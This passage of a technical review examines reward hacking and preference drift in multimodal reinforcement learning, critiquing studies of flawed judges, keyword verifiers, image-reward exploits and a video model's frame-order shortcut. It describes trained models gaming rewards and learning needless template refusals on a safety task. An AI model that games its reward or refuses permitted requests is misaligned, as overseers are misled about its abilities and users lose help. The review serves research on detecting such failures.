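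*Style over Substance* (2026) examined human preferences between AI-written descriptions of emotions and concluded that human labels can contain the shortcut too. Once the researchers removed the influence of style, almost nothing predictable remained in the preferences. One of their checks uses only the pairs in which annotators preferred the description from the model that usually ranked lower. A reward model that had learned only each model's style would get all of these pairs wrong.

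The two kinds of shortcut need different remedies. Developers can address shortcuts from construction by changing how the answers are produced. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) draws the preferred and rejected answers from the same model, so that both have much the same style. This does not address shortcuts from the label, because the candidates still have to be scored, and if the scorer is biased toward detail, the more detailed candidate becomes the preferred answer.

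Shortcut-aware training has the same limit because it needs some pairs in which the text cue fails but the label is right. If a judge always picks the more detailed answer, the text-only model learns to predict every label, and no pair is identified as needing the image. mDPO could even make a wrong label more harmful. If the judge preferred the answer with three bicycles, the image term trains the policy to treat that answer as a better match for the full photograph of two bicycles than for a crop of it, and the anchor term directly raises the answer's probability.

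## Reinforcement learning against a flawed judge or verifier

A preference dataset contains a fixed set of answers, so DPO can teach a policy only the mistakes that the dataset rewards. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers throughout training. If it generates a kind of answer that the evaluator overrates, each update makes such answers more common, even if the reward's designers never anticipated them.

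In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on rewards of varying quality. They then used a stronger model to check whether the answers had improved.

### Three rewards for one task

Most of the experiments use a safety task. Each item pairs an image with a request, and the policy should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled the items as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference answer for each. Every policy first learned to imitate 2,439 reference answers. It then trained with GRPO on 649 clear-cut items and was tested on 320 more.

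The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depends mainly on the risk label and on whether the answer contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot":

| Request | Refusal | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

For a plainly benign request, answering earns a higher reward than refusing. But if the policy is unsure and the request has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns $4.5p - 1.5$ on average and answering earns $1.5 - 4.5p$, so refusing earns more whenever $p$ exceeds one third. In the clear-cut training set, 36% of the requests were risky, so a policy that could not distinguish risky requests from benign ones would earn a slightly higher average reward by refusing everything.

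The outcome-only reward also does not measure an answer's content. Like the other safety rewards, it subtracts 0.01 per word, so for a benign request, a helpful 100-word answer earns about 0.6 and a vague ten-word answer earns about 1.5.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse and adds a bonus of $3\sqrt{c}$ points, where $c$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the policy's answer. If the reference is "There are two bicycles," the answer "There are three bicycles" contains three of its four words and earns 2.6 of a possible 3 points. This reward can separate relevant answers from evasive ones, but a wrong answer can score almost as high as a right one.

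The evidence-aware reward also checks the answer against what the image shows. For the safety task, Qwen3.5-397B listed the contents of each image, with about 19 entries per image. An answer earns a bonus for mentioning things on the list and loses points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

### Measuring reward hacking

The reference judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference answer, and classified whether the policy's answer was hacking. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of answers classified as hacking. The judge's instructions list needless refusals, short template refusals, irrelevant or generic answers, and excessive caution as hacking. A model can have any of these faults without having learned them from a reward, so the RHR alone does not show what training changed.

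Two further measures compare answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The judge scored both from 0 to 10. If $s_i$ is the score of the trained policy's answer to question $i$ and $s_i^0$ the score of the earlier model's answer, the reward-oracle gap (ROG) is

$$\mathrm{ROG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i - s_i^0\big).$$

The formula contains no training reward, despite its name. A negative value means the answers got worse on average. The worse rate is the share of questions on which the score fell.

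The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) brings the training reward $r$ back in. It is the hacking rate among the questions where the trained policy's answer $y$ earns more reward than the earlier answer $y^0$:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\,y \text{ is hacking} \mid r(x,y) > r(x,y^0)\,\big].$$

An invented test of 100 questions shows how it works:

| Change in reward | Questions | Hacking answers | Rate |
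|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 60 | 24 | 40% (NRFR) |
| Did not rise | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% (RHR) |

The NRFR is higher than the RHR, so hacking is more common where the reward rose. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates failures.

The NRFR can't show that by itself, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer had already failed. Suppose the earlier model's answer was also hacking on 20 of the 24 questions. Training would then have created only four of those failures and raised the reward of the other 20. The reward-oracle gap and the worse rate are better evidence because they compare the answers directly. But the judge's prompt always listed the trained policy's answer second and identified it as the trained one, so position bias could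 have affected both measures.

### Results by reward and model size

The table gives the reward hacking rate on the clear-cut safety questions, in percent.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward. With the outcome-only reward, however, nearly all of the improvement came between 2B and 8B, and even the largest model got worse overall. Its reward-oracle gap was −0.64 points, compared with −0.98 for the smallest, and 54.9% of its answers scored lower than before training. Only 18.3% counted as hacking, so at least a third of all its answers got worse in ways the judge did not label as hacking. They could have become thinner, which the penalty on words encourages.

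With the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at all four model sizes, from +0.01 at 8B to +0.48 at 4B. However, 40.0% of individual answers got worse at 2B, 41.7% at 8B and 26.4% at 32B.

The answer-aware reward adds a comparison with the reference answer, but it also changes the points for refusing. This second change probably matters little on clear-cut requests. By the same calculation as before, it only raises the value of $p$ above which refusing is favoured from 33% to 36%. The comparison with the reference answer is therefore the likelier cause of the improvement.

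A test on chart questions gave a similar result outside the safety task. When the reward depended only on answer format, the 2B model's reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

All of these figures depend on a judge from the same model family as the policy. Qwen models also wrote the reference answers and the risk labels. A general bias toward Qwen's style would largely cancel out in the before-and-after comparison, since both answers come from Qwen, but shared mistakes about an image or a shared standard for which requests to refuse would not. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the hacking rates may reflect the judge's biases, and they did not check the rates against large-scale human ratings.

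### Ambiguous requests

The team repeated the training after adding ambiguous requests to both the training set and the test set. These requests made up 182 of the 512 test questions. The 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware reward. If the outcome-only model's rate on the clear-cut questions stayed at 42.6%, it hacked on about 58% of the ambiguous ones.

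A simple explanation for this is that the outcome-only reward gives 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, while the reference answers respond to such requests and add a safety note. Training thus rewards what the judge counts as a failure. This explanation does not cover the rise under the answer-aware reward, which scores refusing an ambiguous request below answering it.

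Yao and colleagues blame the rewards for the increase and argue that harder questions are unlikely to explain all of it. They changed the training and the test together, so their design cannot settle this. Testing one trained policy on both sets of questions would show how much of the increase comes from harder questions alone.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

To compare training algorithms, the researchers used a deliberately absurd reward that did not depend on the image or the risk. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, any other answer containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned −1, with a deduction for long answers.

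With GRPO, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at the three sizes tested. With RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers in its group, it was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B, slightly below GRPO's rate at that size.

One likely reason for the difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the effect of one enormous reward. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is the rewarded sentence, which earns 5, and the other seven earn −1. Standard RLOO gives the sentence an advantage of $5 - (-1) = 6$, while GRPO gives it 2.65. GRPO would still give the sentence 2.65 if it earned 500.

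Yao and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that GRPO is the safest choice when developers doubt their reward. About half the answers were still hacked under GRPO. At 2B, it was also the slowest of the three algorithms to raise the reward, and all three ran for two passes over the data. Since only the hack earns reward here, a slow algorithm will look robust if training stops early. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would separate robustness from speed.

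### Do evidence rewards need a reliable verifier?

The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware reward at every size, although it was meant to be the best of the three. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the keyword check, which a policy can satisfy by mentioning things in the image without using them. The bonus grows with the square root of the share of listed keywords mentioned, so a response that mentions a quarter of them gets half the full bonus.

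The researchers then tried a better verifier on chart questions. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B received the image and graded each response as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, whereas the keyword check had raised it from 25.5% to 27.7% in the 2B safety model. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

That conclusion may well be right, but the comparison is a poor test of it. The two verifiers worked on different tasks, which could explain the opposite results. The chart test also used the same model to provide the training reward and to decide afterwards which answers were hacking. A policy trained to satisfy that judge should get better results from it whether or not it reads charts better. The keyword result is more convincing, though small. The 2.2-point increase is only about seven of the 320 questions,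 but there were increases at all four sizes, ranging from 2.2 to 3.4 points.

Experiments on text give independent reason to distrust keyword checks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to a perfect verifier. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

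Verifiers that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and accuracy levelled off too low. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had begun to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of doing the calculation. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen, since a rare trigger can become common once the policy learns to use it.

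*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, likewise finds that differences in the type of error explain most of the apparent contradictions in this research. For the keyword check on images, the relevant error is false acceptance, because an answer can earn the bonus for "brick wall" and "basket" even if it miscounts the bicycles.

### Aesthetic and prompt-consistency rewards for image generators

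When the policy generates images, the evaluator has to reduce a whole image to one number, which leaves much unchecked. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that optimising such scores has produced blank images, motionless videos and huge text overlays.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1 or 7 billion parameters, on different rewards for about 3,000 steps. One reward, the Human Preference Score (HPS), predicts which images people will like. Another uses Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check whether the requested objects are present. A third, ORM, uses a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

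Each reward mostly improved the scores related to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of prompt consistency, and the images became oversaturated. The metrics for this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM had the opposite effect. The images became simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and the aesthetic scores fell. Deformed objects, such as twisted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, appeared under every reward.

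To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible deformities and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher:

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

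The detector usually gives both images in a pair the same score, so training on it does little to discourage or encourage deformities. HPS ranks the two images at close to chance. The Aesthetic Score, which the team used only for evaluation, was higher for the deformed image in 58% of pairs, so a rise in that score doesn't show that the images are free of deformities.

The last row shows ArtifactReward, the team's remedy. It scores an image by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure tuned the wording of the question on about 200 images. The next table shows the effect on the 7B generator's WISE benchmark scores, which GPT-4o graded and which are rescaled to 100.

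| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.40 | 54.70 | 55.28 |
| HPS | 41.60 | 47.45 | 65.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 44.45 | 51.70 | 54.35 |
| ORM | 44.20 | 58.00 | 59.75 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 42.55 | 66.05 | 58.15 |

As expected, HPS raised visual appeal at the expense of realism, and ArtifactReward more than reversed this trade-off. But ORM improved all three scores, and so did every reward tested in the 1B generator. The harm therefore looks milder on the benchmark than in the images that Hong and colleagues inspected. Either GPT-4o misses some of the deformities, or the images really did improve in other ways despite them.

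*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes another remedy, GARDO, which is based on the idea that reward hacking often occurs where the reward model is uncertain. GARDO uses that uncertainty to adjust the penalty for departing from the reference model. This would not help where the reward model is biased but confident.

### Pref-GRPO and near-equal scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which limits the effect of one enormous reward but magnifies the differences between nearly equal ones. Reward models often give almost identical scores to similar images for the same prompt, so GRPO magnifies differences too small to mean anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for much of the reward hacking in image generation.

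They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With a version of HPS as the reward, image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the images became heavily oversaturated, while the reward kept rising. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Three quality scores not used in training did not reveal the problem. After training on HPS, PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the Aesthetic Score from 6.13 to 6.20. But scores fell on three tests of whether the images matched their prompts, including a drop from 61.30 to 58.77 on UniGenBench. After training on UnifiedReward, even the scores on these tests improved.

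Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge compares every pair of images in the group of $G$, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{1}\big(x_i \succ x_j\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if image $x_i$ beats image $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. An invented group of four images shows what changes. Here the win rates follow the order of the scores.

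| Image | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.280 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.281 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.282 | −0.32 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.290 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

Win rates reduce the influence of a single outlying score, in this case D's. But GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, so any strict ranking of four images produces the same four advantages, however slight the differences. If the judge ranks the images by saturation, the policy is still pushed at full strength towards saturation. Wang, Li and colleagues say that win rates make the method robust to small biases by spreading the rewards out, but this does not hold for a consistent bias.

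In an ablation, win rates seemed to stabilise training, but most of the measured improvement came from using a different judge. When the researchers turned UnifiedReward's scores into win rates without changing the reward model, the drift towards dark images became much weaker, but the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.62 to 64.32. Switching to UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images directly, raised it to 69.46.

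Randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the score only to 67.92. This suggests that random errors do little harm, but it provides little evidence about consistent bias. The extra computing time is moderate. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3.

### A reference judge that resembles the reward

Automatic evaluators can misjudge the benefit of training as well as its harm. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that others had trained with GRPO on a detector-based reward. On 398 new prompts, the study compared one image from this model with the image that a vision-language model chose as the best of 16 from the original model.

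People judged the trained model's images correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. On the first check's images, a detector of the same kind as the training reward measured a lead almost twice as large as people did. A vision-language judge of the same kind as the picker found no lead. Each automatic judge overrated the images that a similar evaluator had helped to produce or choose. The chart experiment by Yao and colleagues has the same weakness in a stronger form, since its training judge and reference judge are the same model.

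Bhatnagar also found that a flawed reward can teach a real skill. When prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, the trained model produced a correct image on a single try for 92% of them. A person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for 52% of them.

### PEARL: checking perception before rewarding reasoning

One response to weak verification is to test whether the policy can read the image. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, then classified its remaining mistakes on a set of mathematics problems. Training had substantially reduced reasoning errors, but errors in reading the diagrams were almost as common as before.

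Their method, PEARL, gives each training question a checklist of simple questions about the image, which GPT-4.1 writes in advance along with the answers. For a question about how much more two bicycles weigh than a scooter, the checklist might ask how many bicycles the picture shows. The policy answers the checklist five times, separately from the main question, and a fixed rule marks the answers. The average mark, $\bar R_p$, has three uses:

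- The checklist marks are themselves a reward, with a weight of 0.1 relative to the main reward.
- If $\bar R_p = 0$, the policy skips the main question and learns nothing from it.
- Otherwise, PEARL multiplies the advantages on the main question by $\min(\bar R_p,\, 0.5)$.

The gate is lenient because, with four checklist questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to open it. The multiplier is then 0.05, a tenth of its maximum, so in practice the weighting does more than the gate to limit the influence of questions whose visual content the policy cannot perceive properly.

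Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.1 before training, 44.2 after GRPO and 47.9 after PEARL. The researchers added the components one at a time:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| With the checklist reward | 45.8 |
| With a new data filter and no Kullback-Leibler penalty | 46.7 |
| With the gate and the weighting | 47.9 |

PEARL uses perception checks both as hard gates and as rewards, although Yao and colleagues cite it as an example of using them as gates instead of rewards. The reward appears to matter more. With the checklist reward alone switched off, the average was only 44.8.

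PEARL does not check whether the reasoning used the image. The policy answers the checklist in separate outputs, and the multiplier is the same for all five answers to the main question. If one answer comes from reading the diagram and another reaches the same result by guessing, both get the same advantage. PEARL can still make the policy better at reading images and reduce the influence of questions where a correct answer was probably luck.

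In a further experiment, the team replaced the checklist with a longer one that drew more visual evidence from a detailed description of each image. The average fell from 47.9 to 45.5. This comparison is cleaner than the one between safety and chart questions because the task and the policy stayed the same. The result suggests that evidence has to be relevant to the question as well as checkable.

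PEARL also helped a newer model. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.0 to 61.1 with GRPO on the same data and rose to 63.5 with PEARL.

### OmniVerifier-M1: rewarding a verifier for locating errors

The alternative is to improve the verifier. A verifier that outputs only "true" or "false" can be right half the time by guessing on a balanced set, and rewarding correct verdicts reinforces the lucky guesses. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a verifier to also locate where an image departs from its prompt, and rewards both correct verdicts and correct locations.

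They compared two ways of showing an error. In one, the verifier explains it in words, and a language model decides whether the explanation matches a reference. In the other, the verifier draws a box around the faulty region, and a rule computes the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the area that the predicted box $A$ and the correct box $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch.

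The two methods produced about equally accurate verifiers. On ViVerBench, a test of visual verification, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and to 0.670 with explanations. Training with boxes was faster, taking 8.7 minutes per step instead of 11.1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also say that a rule-based reward inherently prevents reward hacking, but they did not measure hacking. A rule-based reward has no language model that a persuasive explanation could mislead, but it can still have loopholes. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe models that enlarged their boxes to raise overlap scores. If the faulty region fills a tenth of the picture, a box around the whole picture scores only 0.1, but if the region fills most of the picture, the same box gets a high score.

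The team also tested two ways to combine the rewards. In joint training, a box earns a reward only if the verdict is correct. In decoupled training, the verifier trains on verdicts and boxes as separate tasks. Decoupled training did slightly better, scoring 0.680 against 0.671 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.668 against 0.661 for an older verifier, OmniVerifier-7B. The team suggests that joint training gives a weak verifier little training in finding errors, because it withholds the box reward whenever the verdict is wrong. PEARL's checklist reward does not depend on the main answer, so a policy that gets the main question wrong can still learn from the checklist.

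Decoupled training had uneven effects on OmniVerifier-7B that the averages don't show. Its score rose from 0.527 to 0.710 on counting and from 0.770 to 0.854 on bounding boxes, but fell from 0.728 to 0.589 on robotics, from 0.490 to 0.441 on mazes, and from 0.525 to 0.467 on static physics. The verifier improved most at finding faults that a bounding box can enclose, and a policy trained on its verdicts would face weaker checks on other faults.

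## How preferences drift during training

Preference drift is a shift over time away from the intended standard, either in what a judge rewards or in what a policy produces. Measures such as the newly rewarded failure rate compare a policy before and after training, so they can't show when the change happened or what kept it going.

Researchers use the word "drift" for three different changes. The judge may change, so that the same answer about a picture of bicycles earns a different score in June than in March. The judge may stay the same while each update moves the policy towards answers the judge scores highly, such as ones that mention more baskets and late sun. Or a developer may train in rounds and collect each round's data from the policy the last round produced, so that early mistakes affect the data used in later rounds. All three can happen in one training run, and the average reward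 can rise in every case.

### When the judge changes

Developers replace judges when a newer version comes out, usually without changing the prompt or the score threshold. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it changed 59% of the top-30% selection. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so a developer who read only the justifications would probably have missed the change.

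Zhang and Yang distinguish changes in a judge's origin (all scores move up or down together), order (some answers overtake others) and resolution (different answers get the same score). The GRPO formula implies that a change of origin would cancel out, because the formula subtracts the group's mean, but it still matters wherever a pipeline uses a fixed pass mark. A change of order would alter which answers training makes more likely, and a loss of resolution would leave most groups with no difference in reward to learn from.

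Newer versions of a judge model aren't reliably stricter or more lenient. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of conference submissions that a judge would accept fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed at most five verdicts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested on essay scoring, and the direction varied even within one model family. Both studies used text, but they show that a jump in reward after a change of judge is not evidence that the policy improved.

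*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that changes to a judge's written rubric can also shift its judgments outside the validation data, even when the changes pass validation, and that these shifts can carry over into the policies trained on the judge's labels.

### How a fixed bias grows

Even a fixed judge can cause drift. The reinforcement learning objective given earlier, reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution that we can use to calculate how far a small bias can push the policy.

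For a single input, leave $x$ out of the notation and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the first equation for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

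The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Now suppose the judge's score is $r(y) = q(y) + b\,h(y)$, where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $h$ is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the bonus for having it. Summing the probabilities of the answers with and without the feature gives the odds of the feature under the new policy:

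$$\frac{\pi^*(h=1)}{\pi^*(h=0)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h=1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h=0)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{q/\beta} \mid h=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{q/\beta} \mid h=0]} \times e^{b/\beta}.$$

If quality has the same distribution with and without the feature, the middle factor is 1. With a bonus of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds then rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.39$. A feature that appears in 20% of the reference model's answers (odds of 0.25) appears in about 65% after training (odds of 1.85).

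If the developer runs a second round with the first round's policy as the new reference model, the odds rise by the same factor again, to 13.65, and the share reaches about 93%. The table extends the calculation to further rounds and to a rarer feature.

| Share at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 93% | 99% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |

The rare feature is more worrying in practice because few developers would be alarmed by something that appears in 7% of answers, even though it appears in most of them two rounds later.

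These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs stop early and clip their updates, so they may fall well short of it. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which can make a bonus of 0.2 count for more or less than it does here.
- The feature has no connection with quality. If it also lowered the quality score by 0.1, the net bonus would be 0.1 and the share would reach only 40%. Equal average quality isn't quite enough either, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores.
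- The feature is equally common for every input. If it occurred in 40% of answers to half of the questions and never in the rest, the first round would raise the overall share from 20% to 42%, because training can't amplify what the reference model never writes.
- The judge, the bonus and $\beta$ stay the same, and the second round starts from the first round's policy as its reference. With the original reference model, the optimum would stay at 65% however many rounds the developer ran.

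Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the general formula for a yes-or-no feature and test its prediction on text models (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here. The feature they test is agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

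A reward model then picked the best of a growing number of answers. As the number grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the predicted direction of drift but not its size, because the derivation uses a different procedure from picking the best of several answers.

Saturated colour is a plausible feature of this kind for image generators. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) lists it among the attributes that common image reward models favour, and images became oversaturated under such rewards in two of the experiments in the previous section.

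### Refreshing the reference model

The jump from 65% to 93% comes from replacing the reference model with the latest policy after each round. After $n$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}$, which is what a single round would give with a penalty of $\beta/n$. The penalty keeps each policy close to its predecessor but no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

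*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. The reference model is a mixture proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the latest policy and $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows it. With $\alpha = 1$ and preferences that rank the answers consistently, the advantages add up from round to round until the policy gives one answer every time. With a smaller $\alpha$, the policy does not collapse completely but can still become quite concentrated.

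With the fixed bonus above, this mixture multiplies the original odds by a factor that approaches $e^{b/(\beta(1-\alpha))}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, that limit is $e^4$, so a feature that starts at 20% eventually rises to about 93%, even though the reference model follows the latest policy only halfway.

Repeated training doesn't always lead to a single answer. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can keep cycling among the three. Chen and colleagues observed both settling and cycling with their update rule. They simulated the rule on preference tables built from human ratings, with four responses per table, and did not train a language model.

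### When a video model's shortcut appears

The derivation gives only an end point, not the path to it. To follow the path, Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos and tested many saved versions along the way. Training used a GRPO-style algorithm, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

The test had 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, none of them used in training. The model answered each question twice, once with the video frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. The shortcut score, which Xu calls the visual-hacking score, is the share of questions the model answered the same way both times. A model that relies on the order of events should often change its answer when the frames are shuffled. With five options per question, a model that guessed at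 random on the shuffled video would score about 0.2.

For the first 16 training steps, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. It rose to about 0.91 between steps 16 and 24, then stayed near that level. In a second run with a different random seed, the score rose over the same steps to almost the same level.

The timing of the abrupt increase is striking, but a score of 0.75 is already high, so the model had this tendency from the start. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model that answers from a single frame would also score close to 1. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the video, despite what the paper's title suggests.

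Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that did not depend on frame order:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{base}} - \lambda h.$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the original reward, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. The table gives averages from late in training. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Shortcut score | Accuracy | Correct, same after shuffling | Correct, different after shuffling |
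|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

A stronger penalty lowered the shortcut score, but accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of accuracy that the shortcut had artificially added. The last column partly supports this, since correct answers that depended on frame order rose from 4% to 17% of all answers. However, for each correct answer the model gained that depended on frame order, it lost about three that did not.

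A less flattering explanation is that the reward can favour wrong answers over correct ones. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns nothing, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. With $\lambda = 2$, the correct answer earns −1. A model that can't follow the order of events therefore earns a higher reward by answering wrongly. Some of the penalised answers may also have been legitimate, if a single frame was enough to answer the question.

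The penalty and the shortcut score use the same kind of shuffling, so a model could lower its score by recognising a shuffled video and switching to another option, without understanding the events any better. Testing the penalised models with a different change, such as cutting out the event the question is about, would help rule this out.

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters by training checkpoints from the unpenalised run for 50 more steps each with $\lambda = 1$. The penalty was clearly less effective once the shortcut was established. The shortcut score ended at 0.60 for the checkpoint taken before the rise, came down to between 0.74 and 0.78 for the one taken during it, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 for the one taken after it.

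It is less clear that an early penalty prevents the shortcut. In the run with $\lambda = 1$ from the first step, the score still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. That run also suggests that enough training can reverse an established shortcut, so 50 steps may have been too few for the late correction to work. Xu tested one model and one kind of penalty, and repeated only the unpenalised run with a second seed. The exact steps at which the rise began are unlikely to be the same in other models.

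### Evaluator preference collapse

*Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) describes another way a judge's preferences can come to dominate. The experiment adjusted the weights that determine how often a system uses each of 11 prompting strategies, such as "step by step" and "synthesis", and did not train a model. In each round, DeepSeek-chat answered a task with a sampled strategy and with a fixed baseline, and GPT-4o chose between the answers. A win raised the sampled strategy's weight by 8% and a loss lowered it by 4%.

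The collapse index is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so it is zero when all strategies have equal weight. It was 1.464 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.716 with random verdicts and 0.461 when DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers. The step-by-step strategy ended with 48.4% of the weight under GPT-4o.

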